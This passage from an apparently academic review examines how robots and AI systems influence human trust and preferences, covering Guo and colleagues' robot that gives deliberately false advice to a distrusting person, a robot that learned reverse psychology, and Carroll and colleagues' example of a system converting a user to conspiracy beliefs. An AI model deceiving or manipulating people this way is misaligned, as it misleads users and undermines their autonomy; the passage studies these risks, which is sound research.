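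She might accept false advice about a single building, since it makes her more likely to be protected while she distrusts the robot. But she would be unlikely to endorse it as a policy. If she knew how good the scanner was, she would follow honest advice and lose only 61. Even if she learned only that the robot always advises the opposite of what it finds, she could reverse the advice and lose the same 61. False advice beats honest advice only because she has the wrong idea of the robot, and correcting that idea would help both of them more than either kind of advice does while she still holds it.

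The robot also needs to be right about how she reacts to advice she distrusts. In a simulated mission of 15 buildings that started with low trust, she fell back on her own judgement when she distrusted the robot. A robot that wrongly expected her to do the opposite of what it advised scored −809 on average. A robot that modelled her correctly scored −711 and had no reason to mislead her. Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology between people, but they tested their model only in simulation. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports that a robot also used reverse psychology in a simulated cheat game, after being trained to maximize team performance without regard to trust.

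Guo and colleagues' remedy is to give the robot an extra reward for advice that earns trust. The reward shrinks as the mission goes on. When trust starts high, adding it barely lowers the team's score. When trust starts low and she does the opposite of advice she distrusts, the average score falls from −768 to −833, while her final trust rises from 0.22 to 0.35. The robot still misleads her at the last building, because there is no later building where her trust would be useful.

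### Putting the influence into the model

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that a robot changes a person's expectations and trust whether or not its designer intends it to, so the designer should model that influence openly. They propose a POMDP whose hidden state includes her internal state, such as her trust, comfort and expectations. The robot estimates that state and plans for its own effect on it. If her trust is falling, for example, it might slow down and explain its movements.

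They acknowledge *influential inseparability*, meaning that a robot able to influence a person for the better can use the same means to influence her for the worse. They think leaving this influence out of the model is riskier than including it, because nothing then stops the robot from exploiting it. If the model includes it, a designer can limit it, and they suggest capping how fast the robot may change her trust or adding a penalty that protects her autonomy. They have built neither. Their only data come from students told to steer a robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instruction mostly noticed the difference, with a correlation of 0.69, so a robot's driving affects what people think of it.

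The case for modelling the robot's influence on the person is sound, but a cap on how fast her trust can change would not have stopped Guo and colleagues' robot from giving false advice. The false advice moved her trust by 0.039 and honest advice would have moved it by 0.042, so a cap would have restricted the honest advice first. A useful limit would have to compare her trust with the robot's reliability and allow changes that bring the two closer.

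In an assistance game, the person's beliefs affect the robot's reward only through her actions. Tsoi and colleagues add a separate reward for her satisfaction, and suggest that a robot might exceed low expectations to surprise her pleasantly. Rewarding pleasant surprises also gives the robot a reason, absent from an assistance game, to keep her expectations low.

### When her objective itself moves

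All the tests so far compare her beliefs with a fact, such as what the robot believes, how good its scanner is or what is on the list. Her objective no longer provides such a fact once the robot can change it. Suppose she wants the mugs in the cupboard, but the robot keeps using the shelf, and after a month she has come to prefer it. An assistance game treats the objective as fixed, so a robot that sees her put a mug on the shelf mistakes the effect of its own behaviour for evidence that she probably wanted the shelf all along.

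Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates seeing them at −100, but once they have convinced him, he rates it at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him gives a higher total from the third step on. If it uses only his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but if he had started out as a believer, it would keep drawing him back whenever he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and each either permits influence that seems wrong in some example or is too cautious to be much use.

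They also point out that we can't use the mathematics to determine which influence is legitimate. The same numbers could describe a robot that nags a reluctant person to exercise until she enjoys it, which many people would welcome.

Their most cautious rule allows the robot to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference she might come to have. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. With the mugs, a month of using the shelf fails because it is worse by her original preference. If the robot tells her where it expects to put the next mug, she can correct it, whichever place she prefers, and loses at most a moment of attention. The rule therefore comes close to separating correction from manipulation, as long as the robot talks only about itself.

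But even accurate information about the robot can change what she tries to do. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) considers people who, once a robot frees them from one task, take up another that is worth more to them. A robot trained only on their earlier goals serves them less well than one that anticipates the change. Nobody would call that manipulation, but the paper can count the change as an improvement because it assumes a fixed measure of value behind the goals, a measure Bob does not have.

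Watching for manipulative behaviour may not help much either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) examined 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems and found that existing methods could recognise manipulative tactics, but the tactics recognised did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models asked to predict the change did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but their estimates of its size were systematically wrong.
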